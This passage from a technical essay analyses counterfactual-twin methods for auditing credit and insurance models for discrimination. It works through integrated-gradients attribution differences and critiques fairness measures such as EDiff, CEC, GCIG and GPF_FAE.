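1. **Abduction.** Work out the background factors from her actual file. She has six years in the job, so $u_1 = 6 - 10 + 3 = -1$. She earns 30, so $u_2 = 30 - 20 - 12 + 4 = 2$.
2. **Action.** Set $a$ to 0 and leave the equations for years and income as they are.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute the features with the same background factors. Years become $10 - 1 = 9$, and income becomes $20 + 18 + 2 = 40$.

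Her causal twin is a man who has nine years in the job and earns 40,000 dollars, 10,000 more than she does. His longer job history accounts for 6,000 of the difference, and the direct effect of sex on pay accounts for the other 4,000. His debt is the same as hers because this model has no arrow from sex, job or income to debt.

Here her file determines the background factors exactly. Often it only makes some values more likely than others, and the result is a range of possible twins. Kusner and colleagues therefore state their condition in terms of probabilities. Let $\hat{y}_g$ be the model's prediction for a person after setting the group to $g$ and keeping the background factors as they were. For someone from group $a$ with features $x$, the condition is

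$$\Pr[\hat{y}_b = k \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{y}_a = k \mid x, a]$$

for every prediction $k$ and every other group $b$.

Unlike the flipped twin, the causal twin can reveal something about a group-blind model. Suppose a lender computes the score as 0.2 × years + 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 4, with income and debt in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 0. The woman scores −0.3 and her causal twin scores 1.3, so the lender refuses her but would have approved him. With a shared baseline, years in the job contribute 0.6 less to her score than to his, and income contributes 1.0 less, even though the model applies the same weights to both. If the equations are right, the difference shows that she was refused the loan because of her sex's effect on her career, but not that the lender judges men and women by different criteria.

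### When the twins disagree

Testing the same model with flipped twins and with causal twins can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it discriminates. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that can't observe aggressive driving but knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, its model is group-blind but charges that group more. Including race in a linear model corrects this, because the model can then subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to driving.

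To put numbers on it, suppose that preference for red equals group plus aggression, and that the insurer's risk score is preference minus group, which leaves aggression. A driver from group 0 has an aggression level of 2. With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients gives:

| | Group | Preference for red | Risk score | Contribution of preference | Contribution of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
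| The driver | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flipped twin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Causal twin | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The flipped twin gets a lower risk score than the driver, so by that test the model discriminates. The causal twin gets the same score as the driver, so the model is counterfactually fair. But the attribution vectors of the driver and the causal twin still differ, because the model offsets what it adds for the stronger preference by subtracting the same amount for group. Counterfactual fairness concerns predictions, so a model can satisfy it without giving a person and her causal twin the same explanation. An auditor who compared the explanations could mistake the correction for hidden bias. Popoola and Sheppard leave the relationship between their method and causal definitions of fairness to future work.

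### Using a causal twin to find real people

Alvarez and Ruggieri combine causal twins with matching. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of $35,000. Their causal model predicts that as a man she would have earned $50,796 and had $13,852 in the bank. They then compare how often the bank refused the women whose files are closest to hers and the men whose files are closest to her causal twin's. Ordinary situation testing, the older method they adapt, instead looks for men whose files resemble the woman's own.

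They tried both methods on 5,000 simulated applications, in which being a woman lowered salary and bank balance. The bank's rule used only those two features. With 50 people in each set, their method flagged possible discrimination against 342 of the women (20%), and ordinary situation testing flagged 84 (5%).

The higher count does not by itself make the causal method more accurate. The bank's rule is group-blind, so a man with the same file as a woman always gets the same decision. The extra cases depend on the premise that the women would have had better files as men. That premise is true in the simulation because Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the equations that generated the data, but an auditor would have to defend it for real applicants.

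That is hard to do with data alone. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no unobserved factor influences two or more of the variables in the model, which they acknowledge is difficult to test. They also want the people involved to agree on a "worldview" before the analysis starts. Reasonable people may draw different diagrams. In the credit example in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025), the protected attribute affects the loan size and the applicant's debt. Under that diagram, the debt of the woman in the first table should change too, so her causal twin would be a different man.

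### Can anyone's sex or race be switched?

Some critics think the problem is more basic than choosing the right causal diagram. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea that race works like a treatment in an experiment, which a researcher could apply to one of two otherwise identical people. She argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it. In her view, identifying discrimination requires an understanding of the social practices that make up a category such as race and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices, neither of which a causal effect can supply.

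In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the argument to causal models of sex. They distinguish what sex causes from what it consists in. For comparison, the fact that shops accept banknotes is part of what makes the notes money, not a later effect of their being money. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are likewise part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

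Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the rates were about equal, because more women applied to departments that were harder to get into. A standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. It assumes that researchers can change one relationship and keep the other fixed, which is called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption for sex, because it requires "sex on its own" to be a trait that keeps its meaning however much its links to the rest of social life change.

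Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that before anyone can say what would have happened to a person in another group, they have to decide which imagined worlds to consider, what makes one of them close to the actual world, and what the social categories are. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey, notes that there is no agreement on how to define these categories.

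An auditor can reply that testing a model does not require changing a person. A model that uses sex receives it as a value in a file, whatever sex itself is. The auditor can change that value from 1 to 0 and observe how the score and its attributions change. This is a well-defined experiment on the model, even if no possible change to the applicant corresponds to it.

The reply succeeds for the flipped twin, because the result is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on any theory of sex or race. But whether that fact amounts to discrimination remains open. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe a similar approach in social science, where most researchers on causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Those researchers commonly equate this effect with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute.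 Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether the two are the same, and an auditor who flips an entry in a file has to answer the same question.

Matched twins are two real people, so the auditor doesn't have to imagine changing anyone's sex. But the auditor still has to choose which features to match on. Matching on income treats a woman and a man who both earn 30,000 dollars as equally deserving of credit. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that if it takes a woman more effort to reach that income, comparing her with such a man is unfair to her. An auditor who matches on income is therefore taking a position on whether lower pay is part of her disadvantage or just a fact about her finances.

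The reply defends only one of the two claims an auditor makes with a causal twin. The model's score for a man with nine years in his job and an income of 40,000 dollars is as well defined as any other score. But the claim that this man is who the woman would have been depends on the causal equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri present their method as an answer to Kohler-Hausmann because it lets other features change along with sex. However, the method still keeps the remaining equations the same when it changes sex. In the worked example, each year in the job adds 2,000 dollars to pay both before and after the switch. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there may be no fact about what she would have earned as a man, and better data would not help the auditor find one.

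## What the difference between two attribution vectors measures

A flipped twin differs from the applicant in one feature, so an auditor can work out exactly what comparing their explanations measures. The attribution difference is the applicant's attribution vector minus the twin's, with both computed from the same baseline. It has one entry per feature, and a positive entry for income means that income contributed more to the applicant's score than to the twin's.

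### The entry for one feature

Let $x$ be the applicant's file, $\tilde{x}$ the twin's and $x'$ the shared baseline. The attribution for feature $k$ is its distance from the baseline times the average slope of the score along the path. Write $\bar{s}_k(x)$ for the average slope on the applicant's path and $\bar{s}_k(\tilde{x})$ for the average slope on the twin's. An ordinary feature, meaning any feature except the protected attribute, has the same value in both files. The two distances are therefore equal, and the difference is

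$$D_k = (x_k - x'_k)\,\big[\bar{s}_k(x) - \bar{s}_k(\tilde{x})\big].$$

Both paths start at the same baseline, and at each position along them only the protected attribute differs, while ordinary features such as income and debt have the same values. The average slope for income can therefore differ between the paths only if that slope depends on the protected attribute, which statisticians call an interaction. A model that deducts a fixed amount from every woman's score has no such interaction, so the difference between its two income attributions is zero.

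Even with an interaction, the entry for income is zero if the applicant's income equals the baseline's. It can also be zero if the slopes differ in one direction early on the path and in the other direction later, making their averages equal.

The protected attribute has a different value in each file, so its own entry does not simplify in the same way. With $a$ for the applicant's value, $\tilde{a}$ for the twin's and $a'$ for the baseline's, it is

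$$D_a = (a - a')\,\bar{s}_a(x) - (\tilde{a} - a')\,\bar{s}_a(\tilde{x}).$$

Completeness gives the total. The applicant's attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ and the twin's to $F(\tilde{x}) - F(x')$. The baseline's score cancels in the subtraction, so

$$\sum_k D_k = F(x) - F(\tilde{x}),$$

where the sum includes the protected attribute. If the twins have equal scores, the entries add up to zero, and any positive entry must have negative ones to offset it. In the loan example with an average man as the shared baseline, the man's contributions minus the woman's are +0.75 for income, −1.25 for education, +0.5 for debt and 0 for sex.

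### Three small models

Three models, each with two ordinary features, show what the entries look like. The applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and belongs to group 0 ($a = 0$). The flipped twin differs only in having $a = 1$. The baseline is zero for all three inputs, and each vector lists the contributions of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $a$ in that order.

| Model | Score formula | Applicant's score | Twin's score | Applicant's vector | Twin's vector | Difference |
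|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | $2x_1 + x_2 - a$ | 3 | 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | $2x_1 + x_2 + a(x_2 - x_1)$ | 3 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |

Model 1 is group-blind, so the two explanations have to match. Model 2 subtracts one point for everyone in group 1. Each of its two ordinary features has the same weight in both groups, so the whole penalty appears in the entry for the protected attribute.

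The comparison is meant to catch models like Model 3. For group 0 the score is $2x_1 + x_2$. Setting $a = 1$ changes it to $x_1 + 2x_2$, which swaps the two features' weights. Both twins still score 3, so comparing their scores or decisions would not reveal the swap. The twin's attributions are the average slopes along the path from the baseline, as all three inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for $x_1$ is $2 - a$, which falls from 2 to 1 and averages 1.5. The slope for $x_2$ is $1 + a$, which rises from 1 to 2 and also averages 1.5. The slope for $a$ is $x_2 - x_1$, which is zero throughout.

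If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0, the pair gets the same decision under all three models. Under Popoola and Sheppard's scheme, the pair can therefore fall in Regime B with either Model 2 or Model 3, if the difference is large enough to meet the auditor's cut-off. So "hidden bias" can mean a flat deduction that has not yet changed anyone's loan decision, or a change in how the model weights the applicant's features. The auditor has to look at the separate entries to know which it is.

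### Why only half of the change appears

In Model 3 the weight on $x_1$ drops from 2 to 1 between the groups, but the entry for $x_1$ is only 0.5. Integrated gradients assigns the other 0.5 to the protected attribute, as it did in the loan example when the woman's baseline was an average man.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients is linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sum of the attributions for each. An auditor can therefore split the twin's score into $2x_1$, $x_2$, $-a x_1$ and $a x_2$ and attribute each term separately. The term $-a x_1$ equals −1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's rule divides a product's value among its variables in proportion to their exponents, so $x_1$ and $a$ get −0.5 each. The term $a x_2$ equals +1, so $x_2$ and $a$ get +0.5 each. The protected attribute $a$ therefore gets −0.5 from one term and +0.5 from the other,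 which cancel.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, treat attribution as dividing up a polynomial approximation of the model. They argue that an effect arising from two features together should be attributed only to those two features. Integrated gradients does that here, so the split is not a mistake in the method. But an auditor who wants to know how the weights on income and education changed also needs the part attributed to sex.

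Changing the shared baseline's value for sex doesn't recover the missing half. The two paths start from the same value of $a$ and end one unit apart, so they are half a unit apart on average, whatever that starting value is. For a plain product of the protected attribute and another feature, the other feature's entry is always half the change in its weight times its distance from the baseline.

The fraction depends on the form of the interaction. Squaring $a$ in Model 3 would leave every real applicant's score unchanged, as squaring the guarantor feature did earlier. But the average of $a^2$ along the twin's path is a third, so the twin's vector becomes (1.67, 1.33, 0) and the difference's entries shrink to ±0.33. The size of an entry is therefore a rough guide to the size of the change in weight, even when the calculation is exact.

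An auditor can see the whole change by using two baselines that agree on every ordinary feature but take each twin's own sex. Sex then stays constant along each path. For Model 3, this gives (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), which are the true weights. The first loan table used this method. However, sex can never receive any credit with these baselines. For Model 2, both twins get (2, 1, 0), so the comparison misses the model's one-point penalty. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the two baselines' scores, which differ by that penalty.

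The auditor can also measure the interaction directly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn build their account of interactions on the Möbius transform, which for two features needs only four scores. Take the score with both features at the twin's values, subtract the scores with only one of them at the twin's value, and add back the score with neither, leaving everything else at the baseline. For $x_1$ and $a$ in Model 3 this gives

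$$1 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -1,$$

which is the full change in the weight on $x_1$. The same calculation gives +1 for $x_2$, and in Model 2 it gives 0 for both features. It never scores anyone with $a = 0.5$, so replacing $a$ with $a^2$ makes no difference. But it does require scoring files in which most features are at their baseline values, which may not resemble anyone's.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends integrated gradients from single features to pairs with a method called Integrated Hessians, but this doesn't recover the full change either. The method applies integrated gradients twice to explain each feature's attribution in terms of the other features. For the term $-a x_1$, it gives an interaction of −0.5 and assigns −0.25 each to $a$ and $x_1$ alone, although neither has any effect through that term without the other.

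### Why both twins need the same baseline

Using each group's own average as the baseline for its members might look fairer, since it compares each person with their peers. Popoola and Sheppard show why it spoils the comparison. In their example, one applicant earns 60,000 dollars and belongs to a group with an average income of 50,000. The twin, a matched one whose income is slightly different, earns 62,000 and belongs to a group with an average of 55,000. The model gives income the same weight for everyone, so each contribution is proportional to the distance from the baseline:

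| Baseline | Applicant (earns 60) | Twin (earns 62) | Applicant minus twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own group average | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 55 = 7 | +3 |
| The applicant's group average for both | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 50 = 12 | −2 |

With the shared baseline, the difference of −2 reflects only the difference in income. Using separate baselines adds the 5-point gap between the group averages, giving +3, which has the wrong sign. The model then appears to give the applicant more credit for income than the twin, even though the twin earns more and the model weights income the same way in both files.

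The error occurs even when the twins have the same income. If a flipped twin also earned 60,000, separate baselines would give contributions of 10 and 5, even though the model applies the same weight to both incomes. An auditor could easily wrongly conclude that the model weights men's income twice as heavily as women's.

Popoola and Sheppard therefore require one baseline per pair, a rule they call the consistent baseline principle. They use the average for the applicant's own group and label for both twins. This prevents differences between baselines from being confused with differences between groups, but the result still depends on the baseline, because $D_k$ grows with the applicant's distance from it. Suppose that an applicant earns 10,000 dollars more than the average for her own group and 5,000 more than the average for her twin's. If income interacts with sex through a plain product,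 the entry for income is twice as large with the first baseline as with the second. Starting from the twin instead of the applicant would change the baseline and could therefore halve the entry, even though the model and the two files are the same.

### One person and two group averages

Two months before setting out this principle, the same researchers published a method that relies on separate group baselines. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* calls it Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG). The auditor explains one applicant's score twice instead of comparing the applicant with a twin. Each explanation starts from a different group's average among people with the applicant's true label. The researchers use separate baselines because a single one may hide what is typical of each group. They interpret a large difference between the two explanations as group-dependent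 reasoning by the model.

For a linear model, the difference is easy to calculate. Let $w_k$ be the model's weight on feature $k$, and let $b_{0k}$ and $b_{1k}$ be the two groups' averages. Before any scaling, the entry for feature $k$ is

$$w_k(x_k - b_{0k}) - w_k(x_k - b_{1k}) = w_k(b_{1k} - b_{0k}).$$

Subtracting one attribution from the other cancels the applicant's own value and leaves the weight times the gap between the group averages. This difference is non-zero whenever the model uses a feature on which the group averages differ. In the earlier example, the model treats everyone's income identically, yet the person who earns 60,000 dollars gets an income contribution of 10 measured against one group average and 5 against the other.

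GCIG can give the same value to a model that treats the groups differently and to one that does not. It scales each vector to length one, and for two groups it is then proportional to the distance between the scaled vectors. Its value here is half that distance. Model 3 reverses its weights for one group. If the groups have equal averages on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two baselines are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the applicant's vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the value is 0.16. Model 1 is group-blind. If group 1 averages 0.5 on $x_1$ and all the other averages are zero, the applicant's vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Since (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0) point the same way, the value is again 0.16, although the vectors under Model 1 differ only because the groups have different averages.

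Popoola and Sheppard identify this problem for twins in a later paper. They derive the extra term that separate baselines introduce, a slope times the gap between group averages, and call it "spurious". For a linear model, that term is the entire unscaled GCIG difference. Their criticism is of comparisons between two people, and they don't discuss GCIG, but the algebra is the same.

Their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defends GCIG with the same formula. It argues that the measure penalises reliance on features that produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification". But the formula has no term for justification, so a weight on existing debt counts the same whether debt predicts default well or badly. The formula also holds only before scaling, although the survey presents it as exact. After scaling, the measure also depends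 on the applicant's own values.

The survey defines explanations as fair if people with the same task-relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations, whichever group they belong to. If both of Model 1's features are task-relevant, the model meets this condition with any fixed baseline, but its GCIG can still be well above zero. The survey nonetheless rates GCIG as a "strong" expression of the condition.

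GCIG is better understood as a measure of how much a model relies on features whose averages differ between groups. An auditor may want to know this, especially for a group-blind model, where flipped twins always give a difference of zero. Such reliance would be a reason to look for proxies, but it is not evidence that the model weighs features differently for different groups.

### Turning the difference into one number

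A real model can use dozens of features and score thousands of applicants, so each method reduces the comparison to a single number, and each discards different information.

EDiff, from Germino and colleagues, uses flipped twins. It takes the absolute value of each entry, averages over the people in the dataset and adds up the features, including the protected attribute:

$$\text{EDiff} = \sum_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_k(x_i \mid a=0) - \phi_k(x_i \mid a=1)\big|,$$

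where $\phi_k$ is the attribution for feature $k$. The formula works equally well with integrated gradients. Zero is the ideal, and there is no upper limit.

Absolute values prevent entries of opposite sign from cancelling, so Model 3 gets an EDiff of 1 even though its entries add up to zero. Model 2 also gets 1, so EDiff can't distinguish a flat penalty from a change of weights. It also doesn't show which group benefits, and it depends on how the engineers encoded the data. Suppose flipping sex raises the contribution of the home-owner column by 0.3 and lowers that of the renter column by 0.3. Housing's total contribution stays the same, but these columns add 0.6 to EDiff. Germino and colleagues' version of the Adult Income data has 94 columns after this kind of encoding, so the effect could be considerable. Adding up the entries for each original variable before taking absolute values would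 avoid it.

The CEC score of Popoola and Sheppard compares only the directions of the two vectors. Let $v$ be the applicant's attribution vector and $\tilde{v}$ the twin's, both from the shared baseline. The auditor divides each by its length, measures the distance between the results and halves it:

$$\text{CEC} = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{v}{\|v\|} - \frac{\tilde{v}}{\|\tilde{v}\|} \right\| = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)} = \sin(\theta/2),$$

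where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. The figure for a whole model is the average over all pairs.

In Model 2, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −1) are about 24 degrees apart, and the CEC score is 0.21. In Model 3, (2, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0) are about 18 degrees apart, and the score is 0.16. So Model 3, which reverses its weights, gets a lower score than Model 2, which deducts a point. A score of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Two explanations with no features in common are at right angles and score 0.71. For a score of 1, every feature that helps the applicant must hurt the twin in the same proportion, and vice versa.

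Popoola and Sheppard scale the vectors because their lengths can vary greatly from person to person, and they want to compare proportions. A few variations on the three models show what this removes. All of them keep the same applicant, flipped twin and zero baseline, and use integrated gradients for both measures:

| Model | Score gap | EDiff | CEC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2: one point off for group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
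| Model 2 with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Half of Model 1's score for group 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Model 3: weights reversed for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Model 3 with everything multiplied by 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Model 3 plus a shared feature worth 5 points | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

Halving group 1's score lowers the twin's score by 1.5 points, while subtracting a flat point lowers it by 1. Both models get the same CEC score because the twin's attribution vectors under the two models point in the same direction. If the auditor left sex out of the vectors, the model that halves the score would get a CEC score of zero, since it shrinks the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in equal proportion.

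The last row may matter more in practice. It adds a feature that the model treats identically in both groups and that contributes 5 points to each twin. This makes both vectors longer and brings their directions closer together, so the CEC score falls from 0.16 to 0.06, although the model still reverses the other two weights. A lender whose model relies mainly on one strong credit rating could get a low score for this reason alone. EDiff does not have this problem, but it depends on the scale of the scores, as the row with everything multiplied by 10 shows. An auditor needs to check that two models' scores have a similar range before using EDiff to compare them.

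Scaling also makes the CEC score sensitive to the baseline even when the raw difference is not. In Model 2, moving the baseline for $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the difference at (0, 0, 1) but shrinks the applicant's vector to (1, 0.5, 0) and the twin's to (1, 0.5, −1). The same one-point penalty is now larger relative to the other contributions, so the CEC score rises from 0.21 to 0.36. Applicants close to average will therefore tend to get higher scores than unusual ones for the same penalty.

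Popoola and Sheppard offer a proof that the CEC score is above zero whenever the model weighs a feature differently for the two people, apart from exact coincidences. However, the step from unequal slopes to unequal attributions fails if the feature is at its baseline value. The proof also treats proportional changes in all the attributions as a coincidence that trained models will practically never produce. That is reasonable for weights that result from random variation in training, but a lender could deliberately adopt a rule that reduces all the attributions in proportion. The proof also gives no lower limit above zero, so even a large difference in weights can produce a score close to zero.

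GCIG uses the same scaling, so it also loses magnitude. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* divides each vector by its Euclidean length in the text, but by the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the algorithm. The two versions give different numbers, so a reported GCIG value is hard to interpret without knowing which one the code used.

Unlike the other three measures, GPF_FAE, from Wang and colleagues, compares two sets of attribution vectors. The auditor takes 100 matched pairs, puts one group's vectors in one set and the other group's in a second, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. The distance between the sets is the maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on a kernel, a function that is largest when two vectors are identical and shrinks as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average kernel value within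 the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If the two sets look alike, vectors are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

The auditor then runs a permutation test, shuffling the 200 vectors between the two sets many times and calculating the discrepancy for each shuffle. GPF_FAE is the test's p-value, which is the share of shuffles with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally unfair if GPF_FAE is 0.05 or less. Unlike the other three measures, GPF_FAE is better when it is higher.

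This procedure discards the auditor's pairing. Suppose that in 50 pairs the man's vector is (2, 1) and the woman's is (1, 2), and that in the other 50 the vectors are swapped. The explanations differ in every pair, but the men's and women's sets each contain 50 copies of each vector, so the discrepancy is zero and GPF_FAE is 1, the best possible value. EDiff and CEC would both register a difference in every pair. Whether GPF_FAE is wrong here depends on the question, because it measures group procedural fairness and neither group as a whole is treated differently.

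A p-value also mixes the size of a difference with the strength of the evidence for it. If 100 identical applicants are compared with their flipped twins under Model 2, all the vectors in one set are (2, 1, 0) and all those in the other are (2, 1, −1). Hardly any shuffle separates the sets as well as the real grouping does, so the p-value is close to zero. It would be just as low with a penalty of 0.01. Variation among real applicants can hide a small penalty, but the result then depends on how many pairs the auditor uses. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs on models they had built to be unfair, and the measure detected the unfairness more reliably with more pairs. They chose 100 to balance reliability against computing time.

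With the number of pairs fixed, the measure can still rank models. Wang and colleagues took logistic regression models, which are linear in the logit, and raised the weight on the protected attribute from zero in 50 steps. GPF_FAE fell as the weight grew on all nine datasets. Integrated gradients gave almost the same values as SHAP and took an average of 0.25 seconds per model, compared with 85 for SHAP. But a linear model has no interactions for the two methods to divide differently, so this result doesn't show that they would agree on a neural network that weights features differently for different groups.

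To find out where a difference comes from, Wang and colleagues repeat the test on each feature's attributions separately and flag every feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less. This recovers some of the detail that the overall figure loses, but testing many features can produce false positives. With 36 features, as in the KDD census records they use, the test would flag about two by chance even if the groups' explanations did not differ.

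## When the difference comes from the inputs

A matched twin's attributions can differ from the applicant's because the twin earns less or owes more, even if the model never uses sex. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of the difference comes from the files and how much from the model.

### Splitting the difference in two

For a matched twin, the entry for feature $k$ is the applicant's distance from the baseline times her average slope, minus the twin's distance times his:

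$$D_k = (x_k - x'_k)\,\bar{s}_k(x) - (\tilde{x}_k - x'_k)\,\bar{s}_k(\tilde{x}).$$

Adding and subtracting $(\tilde{x}_k - x'_k)\,\bar{s}_k(x)$ rearranges this into

$$D_k = \underbrace{(x_k - \tilde{x}_k)\,\bar{s}_k(x)}_{\text{input gap}} + \underbrace{(\tilde{x}_k - x'_k)\,\big[\bar{s}_k(x) - \bar{s}_k(\tilde{x})\big]}_{\text{slope gap}}.$$

The input gap is the difference between the two people's values, multiplied by the applicant's average slope. With a flipped twin, this gap is zero for every ordinary feature, so only the slope gap remains.

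A group-blind model can also produce a slope gap, so the gap does not measure discrimination. Suppose the score is income times education, with a baseline of zero for both. A woman has income 1 and education 2, and her matched male twin has income 1 and education 1. Integrated gradients splits each product equally between the two features, so income contributes 1 to her score and 0.5 to his. Their incomes are the same and sex is not an input to the model, yet the entry for income is 0.5. All of that is slope gap, and it arises because income adds more to the score when education is higher.

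Popoola and Sheppard write that if attributions change more than the difference in inputs warrants, the model is discriminating. This is true only if the slopes depend only on group membership. In a neural network, they usually also depend on the other features.

In image classifiers, slopes can change greatly even when no groups are involved. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) starts from the finding that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its integrated-gradient attributions without changing the prediction. The paper introduces a variant of the method and similarly splits the change in the variant's attributions into one term for the model's response and another for the change in how the variant weights the features. By the paper's measure, the variant was up to four orders of magnitude more stable than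 ordinary integrated gradients. Credit files have far fewer features than images, so the problem may be milder there.

The difference can be split into an input gap and a slope gap in more than one way. Suppose the score is the number of years in the current job, capped at 5. With a baseline of zero, a woman with four years gets a contribution of 4 and a man with eight years gets 5, a difference of −1. The formula above splits this into an input gap of −4 and a slope gap of +3. The auditor could equally use the man's slope in the first term and the woman's distance from the baseline in the second, which gives an input gap of −2.5 and a slope gap of +1.5.

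Economists know this problem from the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition. Since 1973 they have used it to divide a gap between two groups' average outcomes, such as wages, into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how the outcome depends on those characteristics. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends the decomposition to models of any form and averages the two possible orders, so that neither group is the reference. In the job example, averaging gives −3.25 and +2.25 for the two parts.

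### What Theorem 1 proves

Popoola and Sheppard offer a theorem in support of their method, under the title "Baseline Consistency Isolates Discrimination". It concerns a differentiable model and a pair of twins with a shared baseline. If the slopes for the ordinary features stay roughly constant along both paths, then

$$D_k \approx (x_k - \tilde{x}_k) \times \text{the slope for feature } k \text{ at the applicant's file}.$$

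Their own networks don't quite meet the requirement that the model be differentiable, because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. This matters little for the theorem, since integrated gradients only needs a slope at almost every point on the path.

Using the same baseline for both twins helps prevent a difference in their inputs from being mistaken for a difference in the rule. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, analyse a parallel mistake in explaining why two populations have different average outcomes. In one example, the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ in both populations, but the average of $x_1$ is 0 in the first and $\mu$ in the second. Functional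 ANOVA, a common technique, measures each feature's effect relative to the population's own average. The effect of $x_1$ is then $x_1$ in one population and $x_1 - \mu$ in the other, so the rule appears to differ although it is the same in both. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues show that a decomposition avoids this error if it does not depend on how the features are distributed in each population. The shared baseline gives the comparison this property within each pair.

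The problem is the theorem's premise that slopes are constant along each path. Both paths start at the same baseline, so a slope that is constant along each must have the same value on both, and the proof does use the slope at the applicant's file for both people. The slope gap is therefore zero by assumption, and where the theorem holds, the whole difference in the ordinary features comes from the inputs.

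The premise also excludes the discrimination that the method is meant to find. Model 3, which reverses its weights for group 1, violates the premise because the slope for $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1 along the twin's path. Model 2, which deducts a point from everyone in group 1, satisfies the premise, but its penalty appears only in the entry for the protected attribute, which the theorem does not cover.

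The theorem shows that a shared baseline removes the distortion that separate baselines introduce, but not that the remaining difference is discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard note that the theorem describes an idealised case and that real twins differ on several features. They expect the approximation to improve as the twins become more alike. But for a group-blind model, the difference itself also shrinks as the twins become more alike, which again points to the inputs as its source.

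### Does match quality limit the leftover?

Proposition 2 in the same paper is the claim, discussed earlier, that unequal weights practically always give a CEC score above zero. Its formal condition is that the slope differs between the applicant's file and the twin's. In a curved model, this is true of almost any two people, including two women, so the condition doesn't pick out differences between groups. Even if unequal weights always produced a positive score, it wouldn't follow that a positive score came from unequal weights.

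Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model that treats the groups identically can still score above zero because the twins' inputs differ. They write that this effect is "bounded by match quality", but they don't prove it. Whether this is true depends on both the unscaled attribution vectors and what happens when the auditor scales them to length one.

For the unscaled vectors, the claim holds if the model is smooth. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, consider models whose slopes change at most in proportion to the change in the input, with a constant of proportionality $L$. If the slope for feature $k$ never exceeds $M$ in size and the feature's range is $r_k$, then

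$$|D_k| \leq \left(M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_k L\right) \|x - \tilde{x}\|.$$

Close twins must then have similar attributions. But Lundstrom and colleagues also prove that this kind of limit can fail in ReLU networks, which Popoola and Sheppard use.

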